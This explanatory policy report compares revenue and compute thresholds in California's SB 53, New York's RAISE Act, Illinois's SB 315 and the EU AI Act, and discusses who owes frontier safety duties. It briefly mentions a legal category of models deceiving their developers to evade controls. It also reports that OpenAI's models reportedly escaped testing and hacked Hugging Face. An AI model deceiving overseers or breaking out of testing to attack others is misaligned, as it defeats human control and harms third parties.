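# Revenue and compute thresholds that exempt smaller AI developers from frontier safety rules

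## What frontier duties are and how a threshold decides who owes them

Frontier safety rules are laws that put special obligations on developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots and coding agents. As of December 2026, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have such laws, while the US Congress has bills but no statute. Each law sets a threshold that only a few companies exceed. Some obligations apply once a developer uses more than a certain amount of computing to train a model, and others apply only if the company also earns more than a certain sum. Lawmakers, AI companies and researchers disagree about what the threshold should measure, how high it should be, and whether a company's size should matter at all if its model might be dangerous.

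### What the duties require

These obligations, or frontier duties, are mostly about disclosure and preparation. *California's SB 53*, by the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy think tank, describes the duties in the Californian law. The largest developers must publish a safety framework, a document that explains how the company identifies and limits catastrophic risks, including those from models it uses only internally. Before releasing a new frontier model, a developer must publish a report on the model's intended uses and the findings of its risk assessment. It must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, and it may not punish employees who raise safety concerns. The EU imposes overlapping duties. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), a developer must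 notify the European Commission, test its model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the machines it runs on against attack.

Frontier duties target rare and very large harms. *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), by the law firm Goodwin, quotes California's definition of such a harm as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. For example, a model might help someone make a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's control. The EU covers a wider range of harms, and the European Commission counts risks to fundamental rights alongside risks to safety and loss of control. Biased hiring software and copyright disputes mostly fall under other rules, which also apply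 to small developers, so an exemption from frontier duties is much narrower than an exemption from AI law.

### Why lawmakers use a number

A numerical threshold settles which developers a frontier AI law covers. Without one, a legislature could order anyone who builds a dangerous model to take precautions, but nobody can say with much confidence which models are dangerous, especially before training them. Companies would have to pay lawyers or risk guessing wrong about whether the law applied to them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by a working group formed after the state's governor vetoed an earlier bill, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule in which the regulator compares some quantity with a fixed value and gives more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it.

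Thresholds are attractive first because they provide certainty, and almost as much because they are easy to apply. Heim and Koessler point out that a developer can easily work out training compute from a model's specifications or records of hardware use, whereas seriously testing what a model can do takes skilled people a long time. A threshold also spares the regulator from examining thousands of models to find the few that deserve attention.

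Thresholds also spare firms that pose little risk or could not bear the cost. Other fields have long used such thresholds, and the California working group cites two. The US Fair Labor Standards Act protects small businesses by exempting those with under $500,000 in yearly revenue from its record-keeping duties. American banks face extra supervision once they hold $250 billion in assets, because the failure of a bank that large would hurt everyone else. AI thresholds are meant to serve both purposes, and much of the disagreement about them comes from people who care about only one.

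### What a threshold can count

Five kinds of test could decide which developers owe frontier duties. A compute test counts the arithmetic operations used to train a model. A revenue test counts what the developer and its affiliates earn in a year, and a spending test counts what the developer spends on AI development. A market-position test would measure how many users or customers depend on the company. A capability trigger applies when someone shows or judges that a model has a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer systems, whatever the model's size or cost.

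| Quantity | What it describes | When it can be known |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The model | Before training, as an estimate; more exactly once training ends |
| Revenue | The company | Before training, from last year's accounts |
| Spending | The company, or a single model if the law counts one training run | Before training, as a budget; exactly once the money has gone |
| Market position | The company | After release, unless earlier products have already established it |
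| Capability | The model | During or after training, usually before release |

The last column matters because some precautions are useful only if they start early. To stop thieves from copying a model, a developer has to secure its computers during training. The California working group also notes that a developer can hardly adopt careful practices for training data if it learns only after release that the law applies. Training compute and revenue both give enough warning. A capability test comes too late for precautions needed before or during training, but early enough for a decision about release.

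The US government has adopted a capability trigger to identify frontier models. An executive order of June 2026, which the Congressional Research Service explains in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, calls for classified tests of what a model can do in cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models qualify as "covered frontier models", according to the order's text in the Federal Register. The framework is voluntary, so the order imposes no frontier duties on the models' developers.

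Outsiders also need a way to check whether a developer crosses the threshold. The California working group describes an earlier New York AI rule that let each company decide whether it was covered, and very many decided they were not. Revenue appears in accounts and tax returns. Firms that rent out chips can confirm how much training compute a developer used without seeing the model's design or data. Capability is harder to confirm because the checker may have to repeat the tests.

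### How to count training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. The totals are so large that they are written in the laws as powers of ten, so 10^26 FLOP is ten times 10^25.

For a language model there is a rule of thumb, which the European Commission includes in its 2025 guidelines for developers:

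training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers that make up the model, and tokens are the fragments of text, often a word or part of one, on which it trains. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, takes about two operations, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameter to improve the next prediction, takes about four more. Many current models are sparse, meaning that they use only a fraction of their parameters for any given token, and for these only the active parameters count.

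Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (1 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13), or 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. That is just above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and far below the 10^26 in the US state laws. Tripling both the parameters and the tokens would multiply the compute by nine, to about 1.1 × 10^26, and put the model above the state threshold as well.

The compute figure in the example is only an estimate. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates the emissions from training AI models, gives a range of 5 to 8 for the multiplier, with 6 as the usual choice. With a multiplier of 5, the same model comes to exactly 10^25 FLOP and does not exceed the EU threshold. The Commission accepts a developer's estimate if it is accurate to within 30%, which here means anything from 0.84 to 1.56 × 10^25. The developer in the example can therefore be sure that it is clear of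 the state laws, but it should keep good records of its estimate for the EU.

Developers can also calculate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, each chip's peak speed, and the share of that speed the chips actually achieved. With either method, someone has to decide which work to count. The Commission includes fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and the compute used to produce private synthetic data, including discarded samples. It excludes safety testing and failed experiments. California's law also includes fine-tuning. Heim and Koessler had argued for counting only the main training run, saying that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute and that re-measuring every altered version would be burdensome.

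*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) puts the cost of compute at $1 per 10^18 FLOP, which is about $10 million for a training run at the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP and $100 million at the state threshold of 10^26. Full operating costs may add another 50 to 100%. Rental prices give a similar estimate. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, which the Commission assumes in a worked example, 10^25 FLOP takes about 5.6 million chip-hours. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, puts the rent at $1.50 to $3 an hour, so a run at the EU threshold would cost $8 million to $17 million, and one at the state threshold ten times that.

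These figures cover one successful run and leave out salaries and earlier experiments. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, reports estimates in the hundreds of millions of dollars for a whole training programme at the 2026 frontier. Even so, a startup with one good funding round could pay for a model above the EU threshold. A model above the state threshold would cost much more, though probably not so much that only the largest companies could afford it.

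Epoch AI's list of large models puts the training compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and that of xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Most developers do not publish this figure, so many entries are educated guesses, some inferred from test scores.

The 10^26 figure comes from President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which required developers to tell the US government about models trained with more than that many operations. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (15 U.S.C., chapter 119, note), but the state laws use the same number.

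### Two kinds of error

Any threshold will catch some developers whose models are harmless (over-inclusion) and miss some whose models are dangerous (under-inclusion). This happens because risk rises gradually while a legal line is sharp, and because the quantity the law measures is only a proxy for risk. Heim and Koessler connect compute to risk in three steps. More training compute tends to lower a model's prediction error, lower error tends to go with greater ability, and greater ability tends to go with greater risk. Each relationship is loose, so the overall relationship between compute and risk is looser still. The Commission, which uses a lower compute line to decide whether a model is general-purpose, acknowledges that compute is an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", as quoted in Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

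A threshold based on company size could easily miss a small company with a very influential model, and the California working group gives the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. The same threshold might cover a large, established firm in another industry that is only experimenting with AI.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error, catching harmless firms or missing dangerous ones, only by increasing the other. Combining a compute test with a revenue test does much the same. If a developer must exceed both thresholds to be covered, the rules catch fewer harmless firms but miss more dangerous ones. If exceeding either is enough, the rules catch more of both.

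A fixed threshold also covers more models over time, because computing gets cheaper and more developers can afford to cross it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the EU threshold by the end of 2028. For the 10^26 threshold, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models by the start of 2027, with 10 in its cautious scenario and 80 in its aggressive one, and over 200 by 2030. Cheaper computing is a reason to raise the threshold, but the additional models shouldn't be assumed harmless. Training methods are improving too, so a 10^26 model built in 2028 should be able to do more than one built in 2025. Better methods also let developers build a model of any given ability with less compute, and some of those models will fall below the threshold, which is a reason to lower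 it.

How many harmless developers a law can acceptably cover depends on what it requires of them. A harmless developer that has to publish a document and run some tests loses time and money, perhaps a lot for a small firm. If the law misses a dangerous developer, the model may go unexamined by anyone outside the company until something goes wrong. Heim and Koessler conclude that a crude test should trigger only light duties, such as notifying the regulator and evaluating the model, and that the evaluation results should decide whether anything more burdensome follows. The California working group likewise wants compute to be a first filter, if lawmakers use it at all. This seems right, but it does not settle whether the first filter should exempt a company for being small.

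Whether these exemptions make sense depends largely on four questions of fact. The first is whether they help small developers challenge the big ones, as supporters believe; it is unclear how much difference they make. The second is whether firms hold back or split themselves up to stay exempt, since a threshold gives them a reason to remain just below it. The third is whether training compute still identifies the most capable models, which the compute tests assume and critics dispute. The fourth is whether capable developers escape the rules altogether, either because they are new and earn little or because they used distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one.

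## The case for exempting developers by revenue, as in California, New York and Illinois

In California, New York and Illinois, every company that trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP must meet a few basic duties. Most frontier duties apply only if the company and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Supporters of this revenue exemption argue that a startup can't handle the same compliance work as a company the size of Google, that companies with the most customers have the most opportunity to cause harm, and that a law without the exemption would probably have failed. California wrote its law first, and the other two states borrowed most of its definitions.

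### The two tests in California's law

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies one test to the model and another to the company. The model must be a frontier model, which the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is one that its developer trains on broad data and designs for many kinds of task, so a weather model would probably not qualify, however much computing it used. Counting integer operations closes a loophole, because chips can do some of the arithmetic in whole numbers, which a count of floating-point operations alone would miss.

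The count covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material change. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for the original run and another 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 reaches the threshold, although neither stage does alone. Unlike the European Commission's guidelines, the statute has no rule on whether to count operations used for synthetic data or failed experiments, so a developer close to the threshold has to decide for itself.

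A developer becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run in which it intends to use more than 10^26 operations, even if the run fails. It also seems to remain one permanently, since the definition covers anyone who "has trained" such a model and includes no way to lose that status.

A frontier developer counts as a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Gross revenue is counted before costs, so a developer that loses billions can still be large. Revenue from any product and any country appears to count, since the definition is not limited to AI products or to sales in California. Money from investors is not revenue, so a startup that has raised $2 billion and sold nothing stays below the threshold.

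The affiliates rule stops a rich company from gaining the exemption by keeping its AI laboratory in a subsidiary that earns little. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, anyone the developer controls, and anyone under the same control, directly or through intermediaries. If a laboratory earns $20 million and its parent earns $30 billion, the laboratory counts as large. Two sister companies that earn $300 million each together exceed the threshold. The revenue of an investor with a 15% stake and no control isn't counted. The act doesn't define control, which leaves some cases unclear, such as a startup that gets most of its money and chips from one cloud company but whose founders keep the votes.

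Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, it applies late to fast-growing companies. A developer that earns $100 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 does not count as large until January 2028, by which time it has had a great many customers for up to a year. The $500 million threshold is also not adjusted for inflation, so it falls a little in real terms every year.

### What smaller developers still owe

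The exemption is partial. California's duties divide as follows:

| Duty | Frontier developer at or below $500 million | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | None | Publish it, follow it, review it yearly, and explain any material change within 30 days |
| Report with each new or substantially modified frontier model | Website, contact route, release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions | The same, plus summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and other steps under the framework |
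| Critical safety incidents | Tell the state within 15 days, or an appropriate authority within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The same |
| Risks from internal use of models | None | Send the state a summary of any assessment, every three months or on another reasonable schedule |
| False or misleading statements | None allowed about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it | The same, and none about compliance with its framework |
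| Employees who work on safety incidents | No retaliation, and notice of their rights | The same, plus an anonymous reporting channel with monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors |
| Civil penalty | None in the act | Up to $1 million per violation |

The report a smaller developer must publish contains almost nothing about danger. It includes the model's intended uses and supported languages, which most developers would write down anyway. The act lets them put this information in a model card, the short document that commonly accompanies a new model.

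The definition of a critical safety incident, which companies must report, is narrow. It covers model theft, tampering or loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. It also covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Only this last kind of incident can be reported before somebody is hurt or something is destroyed. So even if exempt companies had to report these incidents, the state would learn little in advance about a dangerous model.

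The exemption goes beyond the listed duties because the civil penalty, which only the Attorney General can sue for, applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under it, although other state laws might apply. The employment rules have more force, since a worker who suffers retaliation can sue a frontier developer of any size and may recover legal fees. However, these rules protect only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and a small laboratory may have very few of them.

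SB 53 also overrides local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco, for instance, could not require a safety framework from developers that the state has exempted.

### How the threshold reached $500 million

The revenue test was a late addition to SB 53. The bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, had seen the governor veto an earlier and much stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Wiener's press release of 9 July 2025, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, presented SB 53 as a transparency requirement for the largest AI companies. But at that point the bill defined a large developer by computing alone, as anyone who had trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations.

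A week later, a committee of the lower house proposed adding a revenue threshold. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a 16 July hearing, *SB 53* (2025), recommended $100 million a year "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". Since that version of the bill put all its duties on large developers, a startup with revenue below $100 million would have had none.

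By 11 September the figure had risen to $500 million. The committee's second analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists the increase among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns. It also lists the removal of independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill, and three other business associations opposed it unless amended. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, supported it. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, says lobbying by the technology industry weakened the bill, which fits the committee's account.

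Not all of the September changes favored small companies, because the bill now had a lower tier of requirements. A developer that has trained a model above 10^26 FLOP and earns $50 million a year would have been exempt under the July amendments, but the final law requires it to publish the basic report and disclose incidents. A developer that has trained such a model and earns $300 million would have been subject to every requirement in July, including the future audits, and is now subject only to the basic ones. The higher threshold therefore most helped mid-sized companies, with revenue between $100 million and $500 million, and a company with $400 million in sales is hard to describe as a small startup.

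The committee said the first figure was meant to protect startups and listed the second among concessions to opponents. Neither reason justifies a specific amount, and a threshold of $200 million or $1 billion would have been about as easy to defend.

### Who can change the definitions

The Legislature decides whether the threshold stays at $500 million. The July bill would have let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation from 2027. This power had a limit that favored small companies. If the Attorney General found that less well-resourced developers, or developers significantly behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk, the office could only report to the Legislature with a proposal. The September version removed the rulemaking power and instead required the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes every year.

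*Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, a California Department of Technology page that invited public comment, lists the questions the department has to consider: whether "frontier model" still describes models at the frontier, whether "frontier developer" describes developers at the frontier, and whether "large frontier developer" describes "well-resourced" ones. The revenue test is therefore officially a measure of resources, and lawmakers did not present it as a measure of how dangerous a company's models are. The department could recommend a different measure of resources, such as spending or money raised, without departing from the law's purpose.

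The department must also weigh whether a developer can tell in advance if the law will cover it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can check the answer. A revenue test does well on all three, except where control of an affiliate is in doubt. The department must also consider thresholds in federal law and guidance, and align with a definition in federal law or regulation where that suits the act's purposes, though Congress has not yet passed such a definition.

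The department accepted comments until the end of May 2026, and its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. As of 7 August 2026, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in California's register of reports that agencies owe the Legislature, showed no recommendations filed, though the entry may be out of date. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, the governor's announcement of 18 November 2026, concerns the state's next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight.

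Getting the definitions right is somewhat urgent. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, counts the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that an overly broad definition would put unnecessary rules on fairly harmless models, and calls for the definition to change as the technology does. California can revisit the definition in its yearly review, but the review's recommendations have no effect until legislators pass a bill.

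### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally counted a developer as large if it had spent $100 million on computing to train frontier models. A March 2026 amendment introduced the $500 million revenue test and dropped a clause on distilled models. The law takes effect in January 2027.

Law firms disagree about whether New York's amendment kept any of the old cost test, but it probably didn't. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three state laws' definitions as nearly identical, and California's contain no cost test. If New York had kept one, the two laws would cover noticeably different companies.

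The change matters because the two tests cover different developers. A single training run at the 10^26 threshold costs roughly $100 million, so nearly every frontier developer would have counted as large under the original New York test. Under the revenue test, a company that has spent $100 million on a model and earns $50 million a year is exempt from most of the duties. But as computing became cheaper, more developers would gradually have fallen below the cost threshold, while the revenue test doesn't depend on the price of chips.

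Illinois adopted the same structure in SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026, but it also requires companies above the threshold to pay for an independent audit every year. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, notes that neither California nor New York requires audits and that New York has no whistleblower provisions. The audit is a more important addition than Illinois's anonymous reporting channel, with its monthly updates and quarterly summaries. The firm presents the channel as an advance on California, but California's SB 53 already requires large developers to have one.

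Audits make crossing the revenue threshold a much bigger step. In California, a developer that passes $500 million must write, publish and follow more documents, and can be fined up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for a company just over the threshold. Illinois also requires an outside audit each year. Because the definitions nearly match, a growing company that operates in all three states will reach the higher tier in all of them at about the same time. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports that some observers worry the thresholds create a regulatory cliff. That concern is harder to dismiss now that the higher tier can involve audits as well as disclosure.

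### Why supporters want a revenue test

California's lawmakers put the argument from ability to pay on record in the opening findings of SB 53, where they describe their aim as tracking the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Compliance has fixed costs, because writing the framework, running the assessments and dealing with the state take much the same effort however many customers a company has. If the work cost $3 million a year, to take an invented figure, it would consume 0.6% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and 15% for one with revenue of $20 million.

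The compute test already removes most small companies, which makes the cost of compliance a less persuasive reason for a revenue exemption than it first appears. Any developer that remains has probably found about $100 million for a training run, and another $3 million would not ruin it. A better argument is that small developers lack staff. A laboratory with forty engineers may have money from investors but nobody who knows how to write a risk assessment, and the engineers who would have to learn are the same ones who build the model. That is a good reason to excuse it from yearly audits and quarterly summaries, but a weaker reason to excuse it from describing, once, how it tests for dangerous abilities.

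The lawmakers' phrase also groups together two kinds of small company, those behind the frontier and those at it, and the revenue test exempts both. Exempting a company behind the frontier does little harm, since larger companies already offer something more capable, but exempting one at the frontier lifts the framework and risk assessment requirements for a model that may be as powerful as any other.

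Brookings describes the compute and revenue thresholds as a way to target the firms that build the most consequential models. Supporters can also argue that a company with high revenue usually has many users, and so is more likely to have some who want to cause serious harm. If one user in 50 million wanted help with a biological weapon, a service with 500 million users would have about ten such people and a service with one million would probably have none, so it is reasonable to demand more of the larger service. But people with that aim can choose which model to use, and they have every reason to pick one with weak safeguards, whatever its market share.

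Some catastrophic risks don't involve customers. In August 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's own models had escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI is far above the revenue threshold, but a developer with no sales could have the same kind of accident. California's rules on internal use address this kind of risk, but they apply only to large developers.

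The political argument has better evidence behind it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, observes that the strictest state proposals for frontier AI failed while more moderate ones became law. California followed that pattern when SB 1047 failed and SB 53 later became law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the Legislature cites in SB 53, also called for policy that reduces material risks while taking account of innovation. If the choice was between a law that covers only the richest developers and no law, the limited law is better.

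It is hard to know how much the revenue test contributed to the success. The same round of amendments removed SB 53's audits, most of its maximum penalty and the Attorney General's rulemaking power, and any of these changes may have mattered more to the bill's opponents. The Assembly committee had already approved the bill 10–0 after proposing the $100 million figure, so the higher figure was not needed to win its support, though it may have been needed to win over the governor or the companies.

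Illinois offers another version of the political argument. Its legislature passed mandatory audits less than a year after California dropped them, and it kept the exemption for smaller developers. Perhaps promising to leave small developers mostly alone makes it easier for a legislature to pass stricter rules for the large ones, which do most of the frontier work. One example can't establish this, and opinion was also shifting for other reasons, so what was politically possible in 2025 is a poor guide to what is possible now. According to MultiState, OpenAI has endorsed the states' common approach as a basis for a national standard, and Constantin reports that in August 2026 the company asked California to strengthen the same law it had once opposed.

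Two recent reports defend the kind of law these states have passed. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that regulation should start with mandatory transparency because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Ziosi and colleagues see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence. Because companies know the most about their models, the law lets them design their own precautions, requires them to disclose what they find, and gives the government a chance to verify it.

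The case for disclosure does not by itself justify a revenue exemption. Exempt developers don't have to provide frameworks and risk assessments, which are most of the evidence. Losing that evidence is acceptable as long as the large companies' models are clearly ahead, because the state then learns about new dangers from the companies that encounter them first. The loss becomes serious if a small company encounters a new danger first or catches up quickly.

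California's lawmakers also found in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that new legislation may then be needed. The July version of the bill would have required the Attorney General to tell the Legislature if that happened. The final law has no such requirement, although the Department of Technology could raise the matter in its yearly report.

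## The case for a compute threshold that ignores company size, as in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act has no revenue exemption. It puts the same frontier duties on anyone who provides a systemic-risk model, whether that is Google or a startup with no revenue. The reasoning is that a model's dangers come from what it can do, which doesn't depend on how much its developer earns. Supporters of a compute test also think a separate test of company size is mostly unnecessary, since few small companies can pay for a very large training run. Under the EU rules, a developer's size matters only as a reason to simplify its paperwork.

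### How the EU gets from a number to a duty

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as a systemic-risk model if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. These are hard to measure, so the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies were making at the time.

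A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will take before it starts, so the duty to notify the European Commission can begin early. The Commission's *Article 52* page gives the deadline as two weeks after the model meets the condition or after the developer learns that it will. A startup that commits on 1 March to a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have until 15 March to notify the Commission, perhaps a year before it earns any money. If it fails to do so, the Commission can designate the model as posing systemic risk once it finds out.

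The developer can contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission. It has to show that, because of its specific characteristics, the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. According to a law firm's summary, Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the argument must rest on the model's capabilities, so low sales or a small staff won't help. The developer carries the burden of proof. If it doesn't support its arguments well enough, the Commission must reject them and the model keeps its classification.

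In principle, the presumption should become easier to rebut every year. A model trained with just over 10^25 FLOP was near the frontier in 2024 but is probably far behind it now, and a developer could use test results to show this. But good tests require money and expertise, and small developers have the least of both. The word "exceptionally" also suggests that lawmakers expected few rebuttals to succeed.

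### Models below the threshold

Staying below 10^25 FLOP doesn't guarantee an exemption. If benchmarks or other evaluations show that a model below the threshold has high-impact capabilities, the model meets the condition in Article 51 and its developer must notify the Commission. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel.

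When deciding whether to designate a model, the Commission weighs the criteria in an annex to the EU AI Act. *Annex XIII*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, training compute, the model's types of input and output, its benchmark results, its autonomy and access to tools, and its reach. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users there.

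In the EU, having many customers can therefore bring a model under the rules, but having few doesn't exempt it, as low revenue would under a revenue exemption. A developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new and detailed reasons. If the Commission refuses, the developer can ask again six months later.

The differences from California are easiest to see with four imaginary developers that offer their models in both places:

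| Training compute | Yearly revenue | Frontier duties in the EU | Frontier duties in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10^24 FLOP | $5 billion | None, unless the model matches the most advanced ones or the Commission designates it | None |
| 3 × 10^25 FLOP | $20 million | All, unless the developer rebuts the presumption | None |
| 2 × 10^26 FLOP | $20 million | All, unless the developer rebuts the presumption | The basic report, incident reporting and a few others |
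| 2 × 10^26 FLOP | $5 billion | All, unless the developer rebuts the presumption | All |

Only the third developer benefits from California's revenue exemption. The second has no obligations there, even if its revenue were $5 billion, because it falls below California's compute threshold, which is ten times the EU's. Much of the difference in how the two laws treat small companies comes from their compute thresholds.

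### What a covered developer owes

The EU's frontier duties, which come mainly from Article 55 of the EU AI Act, go further than California's. Developers must test their models using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. The EU also directly requires adequate security and risk reduction, whereas California requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework of their own design.

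Article 55 gives little detail about how much developers must do to comply. Most of that detail is in a voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to demonstrate compliance until official technical standards exist. Developers that don't follow the code have to show the Commission another adequate way of complying, which could be harder for a company without a legal department.

Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the code's chapter on frontier models, a developer writes a safety framework that sets out tiers of risk, the precautions it would take at each tier, and how it decides whether a risk is acceptable. The developer must confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. If the startup in the example signed the code and notified the Commission on 15 March, its framework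 would be due by 12 April, and it would also have to complete a full risk assessment before release. CSET, a technology and security research centre at Georgetown University, describes the chapter as going far beyond current industry practice, so even a well-funded startup would probably have to hire people to comply.

Developers have had these duties since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand information, get access to a model for testing, require a developer to reduce risks, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover. The Commission says it will try technical discussions first and use these powers if those aren't enough.

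Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. In its statement on enforcement, the Commission doesn't name the developers that have notified it, but says that most of the relevant ones have signed the code. Outsiders have long had to guess which models are above the threshold. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of only one model available in the EU, Inflection-2, with officially reported training compute above 10^25 FLOP. They had only estimates for others, such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra.

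### Relief for smaller firms

The code of practice opens with recitals that guide how to read the rest. One says that small and medium-sized enterprises and "small mid-caps", the next size up, should be able to comply in simpler ways where this is proportionate, and gives exemption from some reporting commitments as an example. A small developer may therefore send the Commission fewer reports, but it still has to test its model, reduce the risks and protect the model from theft.

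The size limits for this relief are far below California's $500 million. The EU's standard definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise is one with fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of no more than €50 million or a balance sheet of no more than €43 million. The Commission's 2025 recommendation on small mid-caps raised these limits to 750 staff, €150 million and €129 million. A developer with €300 million in revenue and a balance sheet of €300 million would get no size relief under the EU code, but California would exempt it from most frontier duties. Because the EU also limits staff, a laboratory with 1,000 employees and no sales doesn't count as small there, though it would under a test of revenue alone.

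Most small AI companies don't need this relief, because they adapt other companies' models. The Commission generally treats a company that modifies a model as the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which extended several small-firm concessions to small mid-caps. According to its recitals, growing companies face a sudden change when they lose small-firm status and become subject to the rules for large companies. To address this cliff effect, the EU added small mid-caps as an intermediate category. They can now use a simplified form for technical documentation, adjust their quality management to their size, and get priority access to the EU-level sandbox, a supervised environment for trying out new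 systems.

These concessions do little for a frontier developer. The simplified documentation and quality management apply to high-risk AI systems, such as hiring software, and not to the models underneath them. The Omnibus did not change Articles 51, 52 and 55 or the criteria for designating a model.

Even the new limit on fines does not cover frontier duties. For most breaches of the Act, the maximum fine is either a percentage of turnover or a fixed sum, and small mid-caps now face whichever is lower, as small firms already did. But a separate article sets the maximum for providers of general-purpose models at 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €50 million, 3% would be €1.5 million, so the maximum is €15 million, or 30% of a year's sales. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate and would be unlikely to fine a small company that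 much. Still, it is odd that a law with so many concessions for small firms sets the highest maximum, relative to turnover, for the smallest frontier developers.

### Why compute might be the best first filter

Heim and Koessler make the fullest case for a compute test. They argue that a regulator needs an easy way to pick out the few models that deserve a closer look, and that every alternative to compute is either harder to measure or available too late. They don't claim that compute measures danger well.

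The case for a compute threshold rests first on scaling laws, formulas that researchers have fitted to past training runs. In these formulas, a model's prediction error falls by a roughly constant proportion each time compute rises tenfold. This supports the first step in the argument linking compute to risk, that more compute produces more capable models. More capable models also attract more users, who rely on them more heavily, so the models' failures do more damage. If this is right, a compute threshold captures some of the risk from a large customer base without counting customers.

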